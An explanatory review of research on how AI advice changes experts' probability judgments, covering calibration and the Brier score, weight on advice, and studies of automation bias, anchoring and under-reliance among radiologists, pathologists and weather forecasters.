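# How AI Advice Changes the Calibration of Experts' Probability Judgments

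## What calibration is and how the effect of advice is measured

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days sees rain on about seventy of them. Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts state such probabilities at work, increasingly after seeing an AI system's estimate of the same probability. Research on how machine estimates affect experts' estimates goes back at least to the early 1970s, when the machine was a statistical program for predicting rain.

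Suppose a doctor examines a patient and puts the chance of a certain disease at 30%. An AI system, working from the patient's record, puts it at 60%, and the doctor enters a final estimate of 40%. Nobody can tell from this patient alone whether 40% was a good estimate. Events with a 40% chance happen often, so finding that the patient has the disease would not show that 60% was the better estimate. Judging the doctor's estimates, or the AI system's effect on them, requires many cases and a way to score the estimates.

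### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Poorly calibrated experts may be overconfident, stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy warrants, or underconfident, stating probabilities too far from 0 or 1.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be of little use. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, covers 734 American weather stations, where rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods. A forecaster who gave a 22% chance of rain for every period would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because the forecasts would lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

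The usual score for probability judgments rewards both. It is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability stated for case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

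Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to take the score apart. Sort the cases into groups by the probability the judge stated. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between what the judge said in each group and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and it is the form that discrimination takes inside the score. Base-rate uncertainty is $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, where $\bar{o}$ is the overall frequency. It measures how hard the task is, and the judge has no control over it. (Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", so that a high reliability is bad. It is an unfortunate name.)

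An expert might say 90% on 100 cases, of which 70 turn out to be events, and 10% on another 100, of which 30 do. Half of all the cases are events, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. The stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 0.2 in each group, so the calibration error is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The observed frequencies also differ from the overall frequency by 0.2, so the resolution is 0.04 too. The expert's overstatement therefore cancels the benefit of telling the two groups apart, and the score is 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% every time.

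| Stated probabilities | What happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 95% and 5% | 80% and 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| 95% and 5% | 70% and 30% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |

The last two rows show two possible effects of AI advice on this expert. In both, the expert becomes more confident and now says 95% and 5%. In the first, the advice also adds information: ten events move into the high group and ten non-events move out, so the frequencies become 80% and 20%. The score falls to 0.1825. Calibration improves despite the greater confidence, because the frequencies moved further than the stated probabilities did. In the bottom row, the advice raises confidence without adding information, and the score rises to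 0.2725, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. Because the stated probabilities are the same in both rows, an observer who recorded only those could not distinguish the two cases.

In the 70%-and-30% row, the expert has learned nothing new about the cases and has only made the probabilities less extreme, yet the Brier score still improves, falling to 0.21. A better Brier score after AI advice therefore does not by itself show that experts got better at telling the cases apart.

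Sharper but worse forecasts also occur in practice. The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven to nine days ahead came from computer systems with no human intervention. Bickel and colleagues found that in the warm season the nine-day forecasts varied more, and so were sharper, than the one-day forecasts. The nine-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.197, worse than the 0.171 they would have scored by always giving the base rate.

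### Three quantities that studies call confidence

Researchers who study advice ask people for different kinds of judgments but call them all "confidence", so results from one study may not apply to another.

Some studies ask for the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow or disease in a patient. Others ask for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer is right, usually on a scale from 50% to 100%. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) calls the first kind of target event external to the judge ("It will rain") and the second internal (the judge's prediction about rain is correct). The two probabilities can move in opposite directions. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 30% would answer "no disease" with 70% confidence. If the doctor moves to 40% after seeing an AI system's estimate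 of 60%, the probability of disease rises by ten percentage points and the doctor's confidence in "no disease" falls by ten.

A third type of study asks for an interval, a range that should contain the true value, say, 90% of the time. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. An early experiment suggests that the form of the question can matter a lot. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) had four experienced forecasters in Denver predict high and low temperatures. Two of them chose ranges that they believed had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature, and the ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time. The other two were given ranges with fixed widths of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit and supplied the probabilities themselves. Their probabilities averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside the ranges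 46% and 66% of the time. With only two people in each group, the second pair may simply have been more overconfident. But in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel found that the same 70 analysts were overconfident with intervals and underconfident about true-or-false answers.

### Weight on advice

The standard measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight on advice:

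$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The doctor's estimate rose from 30% to 40% when the advice was 60%, so the weight on the advice is 10/30, or one third. A weight of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the doctor adopted it fully.

A shift of one third is about typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Only how good the adviser sounded independently predicted the overall weight. Age, gender and culture made no difference. Most of this research used human advisers and everyday quantities such as rents or distances, so it gives only a rough expectation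 for experts with AI advice.

A weight of one third is below the one half that Bailey and colleagues treat as the rational benchmark, because averaging two independent estimates usually beats either one. The benchmark assumes that the two parties are about equally accurate and that their errors are independent. If the AI system is far more accurate than the doctor, the weight should be higher. If the system is reading the same X-ray as the doctor and little else, its estimate partly duplicates the doctor's. The weight on advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but only outcomes can show whether they should have moved that far.

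Even if an AI system is well calibrated, its probability may not be the right one for a doctor to adopt for a particular patient. Of all the patients to whom the system gives 60%, about 60% may have the disease. But the doctor has seen that this patient looks well and has no fever, and among patients like that the figure might be 35%. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, a theoretical paper about a decision maker who consults an expert, suggests that one cannot usefully define an adviser's calibration apart from the person receiving the advice. That is a strong claim, and the ordinary definition works well enough for scoring advice over many cases. But the paper is right about the single case, where the doctor needs to know what the 60% adds to what they already know.

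The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. It therefore can't capture how people respond to agreement, which sometimes should change their judgment. For example, if a doctor and an AI system start from even odds and each reach 70% from independent evidence, the combined evidence justifies about 84%. An average weight can also hide how individuals used the advice. If one doctor in three copies the AI system and the other two ignore it, the average is one third, although no doctor compromised. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examine this problem of mixed strategies in a meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*.

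The oldest use of the ratio to measure how working experts respond to machine advice dates from the winter of 1972–73. Murphy and Winkler had fifteen forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle state the chance of rain using everything they had except a computer forecast called PEATMOS, then state it again after seeing PEATMOS. The forecasters moved 18% of the way toward the computer forecast in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. PEATMOS was slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse than them in Seattle. They therefore gave it about the same weight in both cities, although it deserved more in Great Falls, and their scores hardly changed in either.

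### What the main study designs can show

That experiment is an example of the before-and-after design, in which each person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives another estimate. It is the only common design that yields a weight on advice for each person and each case. One drawback is that people who have just written down an estimate may feel some attachment to it. Murphy and Winkler also pointed out that their forecasters had looked at every other source of information before they reached PEATMOS, so it had less room to influence them than it would have had on an ordinary shift. In a hospital, the AI system's estimate may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the file, in which case there is no first estimate to measure from.

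The alternative is to randomly assign some people, or some cases, to receive advice and withhold it from the rest. Comparing the two sets of judgments shows how advice affects calibration, discrimination and the overall Brier score, without requiring anyone to give an estimate before seeing the advice. The comparison cannot show how much any one person's judgment changed.

The measured effect of advice depends a good deal on whether people must look at it. Sieck and Arkes asked students to judge from five facts whether survey respondents favored physician-assisted suicide, and let some of them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. The students seldom consulted it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Sieck and Arkes also describe an emergency room that tried out an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease. Once its use became optional, the physicians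 applied it to only 2.8% of patients. An experiment that shows everyone the AI system's number therefore estimates the effect of seeing advice, which can be much larger than the effect of having it available.

If the AI system is usually right, a doctor who weighs its advice carefully and one who copies it blindly will look alike in both designs, since both move toward the correct answer. To tell them apart, researchers make some of the advice deliberately wrong. For the same patient, they might show 60% to half the doctors and 10% to the other half. If the final estimates average 40% in the first group and 25% in the second, the 50-point difference in the advice has produced a 15-point difference in judgment, which nothing about the patient can explain. This is the cleanest way to measure how strongly a displayed number influences judgment. Researchers can learn little from it about net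 harm in practice, because that depends on how often the real system errs, and experimenters usually plant errors more often than deployed systems make them. People who catch several planted errors may also start to distrust the rest of the advice.

To find out what happens to the expert's own skill, researchers have to take the advice away and test people again. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, did this with 300 novices. They first judged the probability that a white blood cell was of a cancerous type, and saw the correct answer after each judgment. They then judged more cells and saw an AI system's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no answers.

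By the last phase, participants had practiced a lot and were playing for a four-dollar bonus that depended on their Brier score, so comparing only the first and last phases could confuse these influences with the effect of the AI. The experimenters could instead compare changes across three groups that saw the same system's predictions in different forms, which removes the effects of practice and the bonus that all groups shared. Because every group saw the AI's predictions, the design is better at measuring differences between displays than the effect of AI itself. The last test also took place in the same session, so it can't show whether skills fade over a longer period.

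### How well calibrated experts are without advice

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) used operational and experimental results from the United States to show that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Bickel and colleagues assembled a much larger record of 1.4 million National Weather Service rain forecasts from 2008 to 2010, which mostly supports this finding. The penalty for miscalibration was roughly a tenth of the reward for resolution.

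The forecasts were slightly too low on average. Next-day rain probabilities in the cool season averaged 20%, but it rained 22% of the time. Three-day-ahead probabilities in the warm season averaged 16%, against 22%. Some of this gap may come from the website, which did not display 0% and seldom displayed 10%, so the researchers had to count blanks as zero. Most of the warm-season figures also failed a strict statistical test of calibration, but the test is very demanding with samples of this size. For example, ten thousand forecasts of 50% would fail it if it rained 52% of the time. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* found a different pattern in that channel's near-term forecasts, which were well calibrated between 40% and 90% but poorly calibrated below 30% and above 90%.

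Calling any of these judgments unaided may be misleading. Weather Service forecasters have had computer guidance since PEATMOS, and their published forecasts combine human judgment with computer output. The first estimates in Great Falls and Seattle, made before the computer forecast came out, are closer to unaided judgment, but the samples were too small to draw many conclusions about calibration.

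Quick feedback may not be enough to explain why forecasters are so well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel group them with racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who are also very well calibrated, and note that all of these people find out quickly whether they were right. But when Sieck and Arkes gave students the right answers during practice, it did not reduce their overconfidence. Only enhanced feedback about their calibration did, and the students who received it then relied more on the equation and performed better.

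Physicians are the other well-studied group. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave short descriptions of patients to 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians and about half still in residency. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

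| Condition | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive test: median estimate (evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) |

They did no better when the researchers supplied all the figures. The researchers described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test gives one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put the same question to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and got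 the same median. Those physicians also overestimated the probability of disease in all six of the study's clinical scenarios. The smallest overestimate was for COVID-19 after a positive test, where they estimated 99% and the evidence-based figure was 95%.

Both surveys compare doctors' estimates with published evidence about similar patients. Neither followed real patients to see who was ill, so they do not strictly measure calibration. Doctors also have more information about a real patient than a paragraph provides. Even so, these limitations probably do not fully explain gaps this large.

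A test result is a kind of advice, and Morgan and colleagues' study is most useful for research on AI advice because it separated practitioners' starting estimates from their updates. They calculated the likelihood ratio each practitioner had implicitly used, which is the factor by which the result multiplied the odds of disease. For a positive exercise stress test, the median practitioner used 21, far above the 2 to 2.7 that the evidence supports. For a positive urine culture, the median was 9, which is correct. The practitioners gave the urine culture the right weight but still estimated an 80% chance of a condition whose actual chance was at most 8%, because their starting estimates were far too high. A study that measured only their response to the evidence would have missed this error.

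Overestimating a probability is also different from being overconfident. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 95% when the evidence supports 46–65% is doing both. A doctor who puts the chance of breast cancer at 5% when the true figure is 0.3% overestimates the risk, but is less certain than they should be that the patient doesn't have cancer. AI advice that made the second doctor more certain of this would improve their estimate.

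So the same shift in judgment can help one expert and harm another. A forecaster who says 16% where rain comes 22% of the time gains from advice that raises the estimate, but a physician who says 80% for pneumonia does not. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* shows a similar effect on overall confidence in its experiment with white blood cells. The novices began badly overconfident. Nearly half their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, but only about 70% of their calls were right. The AI system was right 94% of the time. One group saw its probabilities after recalibration, when they were accurate and mostly near 0 or 1, and that group's own calibration did not improve once the system was removed. Another group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while its discrimination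 improved no more than any other group's. These novices had picked up the system's caution, which offset their overconfidence. Experts who start out underconfident might well pick up the same caution and become less well calibrated.

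## The view that AI advice pulls experts too far toward its answer

Many researchers worry that experts give AI advice more weight than it deserves. On this view, a doctor who has seen an AI estimate of 60% can no longer judge the patient independently. The doctor starts from 60%, notices the signs that fit it, and adjusts too little. If the estimate is wrong, the doctor who was supposed to catch the error makes a smaller one in the same direction.

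The worry combines anchoring and automation bias. People anchor when they move their judgment closer to a number they have seen than its value as evidence justifies. They show automation bias when they give a machine's output too much weight relative to their own information. This can lead them to adopt a wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, trace the term "automation bias" to Mosier and colleagues, who studied accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight management systems.

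### How a number on the screen could take hold

In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. One explanation is that people adjust away from the number only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a doctor would accept any probability from 25% to 40% for a certain patient. The doctor would adjust down to 40% after seeing an AI estimate of 60%, but up to 25% after seeing an estimate of 10%. This can happen even if the doctor doesn't trust the AI, so a warning that the AI is unreliable might not prevent it.

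Seeing the AI's answer may also change which evidence the expert looks for. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an invented example. A radiologist is uneasy about the spiky edges of a breast lesion, but the AI system has given it a low malignancy score. The radiologist sets the unease aside and reports the lesion as probably benign, and a biopsy later shows invasive cancer.

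Selective search can also favor the expert's own first answer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI system's estimate. When the experts' first estimates were mistaken, they followed the AI more closely if its estimate resembled their own. The paper also describes a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgment after the AI had agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. A second reader's agreement is normally reassuring, but it shouldn't be when both readers tend to make the same mistakes.

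Following the system also saves effort, and when it flags nothing, experts have no particular finding to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study is a clear example of omission, though its figures are a poor guide to ordinary screening because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more as the output becomes harder to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one.

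Time pressure should make this pull toward the AI's answer stronger. In the tumor-cell experiment, experts made half their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The difference may reflect strained attention, but it may also be sensible, since the experts had less reason to trust themselves when rushed. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 15.3 points with the countdown and 13.6 without it. The countdown also weakened their tendency to follow an AI that shared their mistakes, which the researchers had not expected.

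Mikhaylova and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which people treat the accuracy of the system as if it were the probability of the event. Suppose a system flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, and 5% of patients have it. Among 1,000 patients, the system flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of disease after a flag:

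$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{45}{140} \approx 32\%$$

A doctor who thinks "the system catches 90% of cases, so this patient is 90% likely to be ill" has ignored how rare the disease is. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey made the same kind of error with test results, so we can reasonably expect it with AI flags. But the proposal fits yes-or-no flags better than probabilities. A well-calibrated AI probability already accounts for how common the disease is among patients like those used to calibrate it, so a doctor who also adjusted for this would count it twice.

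### Telling an excessive pull from a justified one

Experts should move toward good advice, even though it will sometimes lead them into error. Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor on 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 26 times, and the system will be right in 18 of those disagreements and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always defers to the system loses 8 correct answers and gains 18. So evidence that experts dropped correct answers after seeing AI advice does not show that they gave it too much weight.

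In the tumor-cell experiment, AI advice reduced experts' average error even though it reversed more correct answers than wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI led an expert to change their answer on whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of the sample, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. This happened in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. Experts corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Those 38 cases are the paper's "automation bias rate" of 7%, which is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two measures can disagree because the count of reversals includes a two-point shift across the threshold but excludes a thirty-point improvement that doesn't cross it.

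The paper counts any systematic shift toward the AI as anchoring, which is a looser definition than the one used here. In its statistical model, the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. This is close to an even split, which would be about right for two equally accurate and independent judges. The experts also moved toward the AI, although less, when its estimate was further from the truth than their own. This is better evidence that they moved too far, but it isn't conclusive, because they could not know which cases those were. Experts who look at the same image twice will give somewhat different answers, and no one repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened even without its advice.

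The reason for a shift matters too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. The first group had new evidence from the image, while the second had only the AI's opinion, which may still have been worth following. This division is rough because people aren't always good at reporting why they changed their minds.

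### When researchers make the advice wrong

The best-known evidence for an excessive pull is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

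| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are very large differences, and even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. But the study compared right advice with wrong advice, so the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The researchers also wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the source, and 30% of the rest were wrong. Finally, the radiologists gave categories instead of probabilities. One who was almost undecided between two categories could switch after a tiny change in probability, so the data don't show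 how far the advice moved their judgments.

Later experiments have filled some of these gaps. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI, using a graded scale of suspicion that is closer to a probability. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. With three readers at each level, the study is too small to show that experts are immune, but it suggests that the collapse among experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment isn't inevitable.

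Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper division between early and advanced trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a percentage labeled as the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw an appropriate percentage for some cases and, for others, a misleading one that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Residents early in their training chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with an appropriate estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

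The early residents' accuracy fell most, from 92% to 48%, when they saw a misleadingly low AI risk for a cancer, which is the most serious error for patients. The experiment may overstate how well training protects against misleading advice, because someone who knows the field can easily spot an estimate that is off by 40 points or more. An advanced resident might well accept an error of 15 points. The residents also saw a sentence interpreting each percentage, so the number alone may not have caused the effect.

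Language models give advice in prose, which could make errors harder to notice. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model as they wished. One group received the model's normal suggestions. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically serious errors for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so the course did not fully protect them. The trial can't show whether the course helped at all, because it included no untrained physicians. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a partly prospective 2025 study, found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Most of that benefit disappeared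 when the models' answers were biased.

It is unclear whether experts follow AI advice too closely because it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. If this result holds generally, much of what researchers call automation bias is a tendency to trust confident-looking advice from any source.

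### Vulnerability and average effect

Critics of this view reasonably object that errors are far more common in these experiments than in real use, and that the error rate greatly affects overall accuracy. The inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment got 79.7% of mammograms right with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, they get about 62% right overall. If 5% are wrong, they get about 77% right. This second estimate holds only if radiologists follow advice to the same extent at both error rates, and they may not. A radiologist who sees an error only once a month may be less alert to it than one who sees an error every few minutes.

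*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the balance because it used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. Eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The possible diagnoses ranged from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade precancerous changes to invasive cancer. For each slide, the system showed its diagnosis, a confidence score and a map of the areas that had influenced that diagnosis.

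The slides included 39 cancers, which makes 312 readings across the eight pathologists. The pathologists found 82.7% of the cancers without AI and 88.8% with it, so misses fell from about 54 to 35. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses, all on the same six slides, several of which were damaged or awkwardly cut. In five cases, a pathologist who had found the cancer when working alone missed it when shown the AI's wrong answer.

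These five readings are the study's evidence of over-reliance. The system had shown low confidence on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists apparently disregarded this and accepted its diagnoses of normal tissue or low-grade changes. One specialist rejected a low-grade answer from the AI but diagnosed high-grade changes, one step short of cancer. This would fit insufficient adjustment from an anchor, although a single case is weak evidence. In 15 other misses, the system had correctly identified the cancer and the pathologists overruled it. In this study, they missed more cancers by rejecting correct advice than by abandoning a correct diagnosis of their own.

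The largest trial, MASAI, also makes it hard to argue that over-reliance cancels the benefits of a good AI system. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported mammography screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Besides advising radiologists, the AI sorted the images into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, so the trial can't show how much weight the radiologists gave to its output.

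Even if AI advice helps experts on average, they may still follow it too closely and would then do better by relying on it less in some cases. To test this, researchers would need experts' probabilities with and without a working system, on cases where its errors occur at their natural rate. They could then check whether giving the system's estimate less weight would have improved the experts' Brier scores.

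### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Researchers can test for anchoring without planting errors in the AI's answers by varying when experts see them. An expert who sees the X-ray before the AI's answer ends up with the same information as one who sees both together, so their final judgments should be the same on average. If the averages differ, at least one of the experts is giving some of that information the wrong weight.

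Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran this test with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own judgments first and could revise them after seeing the output. The AI showed a confidence score for every finding and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more.

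Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once agreed with it slightly more often than those who judged first, on 91% of findings against 89%. Most findings were absent and easy to rule out, which made the overall difference smaller. When the AI had flagged a finding, 71% of judgments in the AI-at-once group reported it as present, against 65% in the judge-first group. This gap came mainly from non-urgent findings. It was smaller for critical findings (67% against 65%), perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

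The red triangle provides the most convincing evidence of an excessive pull. The radiologists could see the scores, and a score of 60% means almost the same as 59%, so sensible use of the scores would make them only slightly more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than just below it. Yet the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI at once, and by 11 points among those who judged first. The 24-point jump seems far too large, although some of it could be defended because the researchers had warned participants that the scores might not be true probabilities, and the triangle showed where the developers had set the threshold.

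Judging first did not clearly improve accuracy, though. On the findings about which radiologists usually agree, the AI-at-once group did better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Over all findings, accuracy was 91% in the AI-at-once group, 90% in the judge-first group and 94% for the AI alone. With so few participants, none of the differences between the groups is reliable. The judge-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, and only about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, this looks like a pull toward their own first answers, which probably made them somewhat less accurate.

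Earlier experiments with laypeople were similarly mixed. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found that judging before seeing the AI's advice brought small gains, one found no difference, and one found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice. Mikhaylova and colleagues warn that it can also lead people to rely on the AI too little. The MASAI radiologists used a version of this order. Conti and colleagues note that they read each image first without the AI's marks on suspicious areas and then with them.

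People are also more likely to give up their first answer when they are less sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students who had rated their confidence at 1 adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5. This was an exploratory analysis of a small lay sample. Confidence mattered much less among the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where each additional point on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of only about 0.03 in the weight they gave the AI's estimate.

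It makes sense for experts to resist the AI when they feel confident only if they are more often right when they feel that way. An overconfident expert who judges before seeing the AI's answer will defend wrong answers as firmly as right ones, so a stronger pull from the AI could improve that expert's judgments.

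## The view that experts use AI advice too little and count shared evidence twice

Experts also reject a lot of good advice. The French pathologists who read throat biopsies missed three times as many cancers by overruling correct AI advice as by abandoning their own correct diagnosis. This looks like automation neglect, in which people give a machine's output too little weight relative to their own information. A general dislike of machines probably doesn't explain it, since *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

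Experts who give good AI advice too little weight lose some of its benefit, but they still do better than if they had ignored it. Some economists think experts also make a second error, called signal dependence neglect, which can make good advice harmful. A radiologist and an AI system often look at the same X-ray, and a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence counts that X-ray twice. Someone can make both errors at once, giving the AI too little weight in general but still adjusting too much for a particular patient.

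### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The main evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and had them judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

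The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

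The researchers needed the same radiologist's estimate for the same patient with and without AI to study how advice changes a judgment. One group of 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. Another 35 judged 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The other 159 saw each patient only once. Radiologists moved toward a prediction on the screen but not toward one from an earlier session, which suggests that the two-week gap was long enough.

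Most chest findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience each estimated the probability that a patient had a given finding after seeing the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

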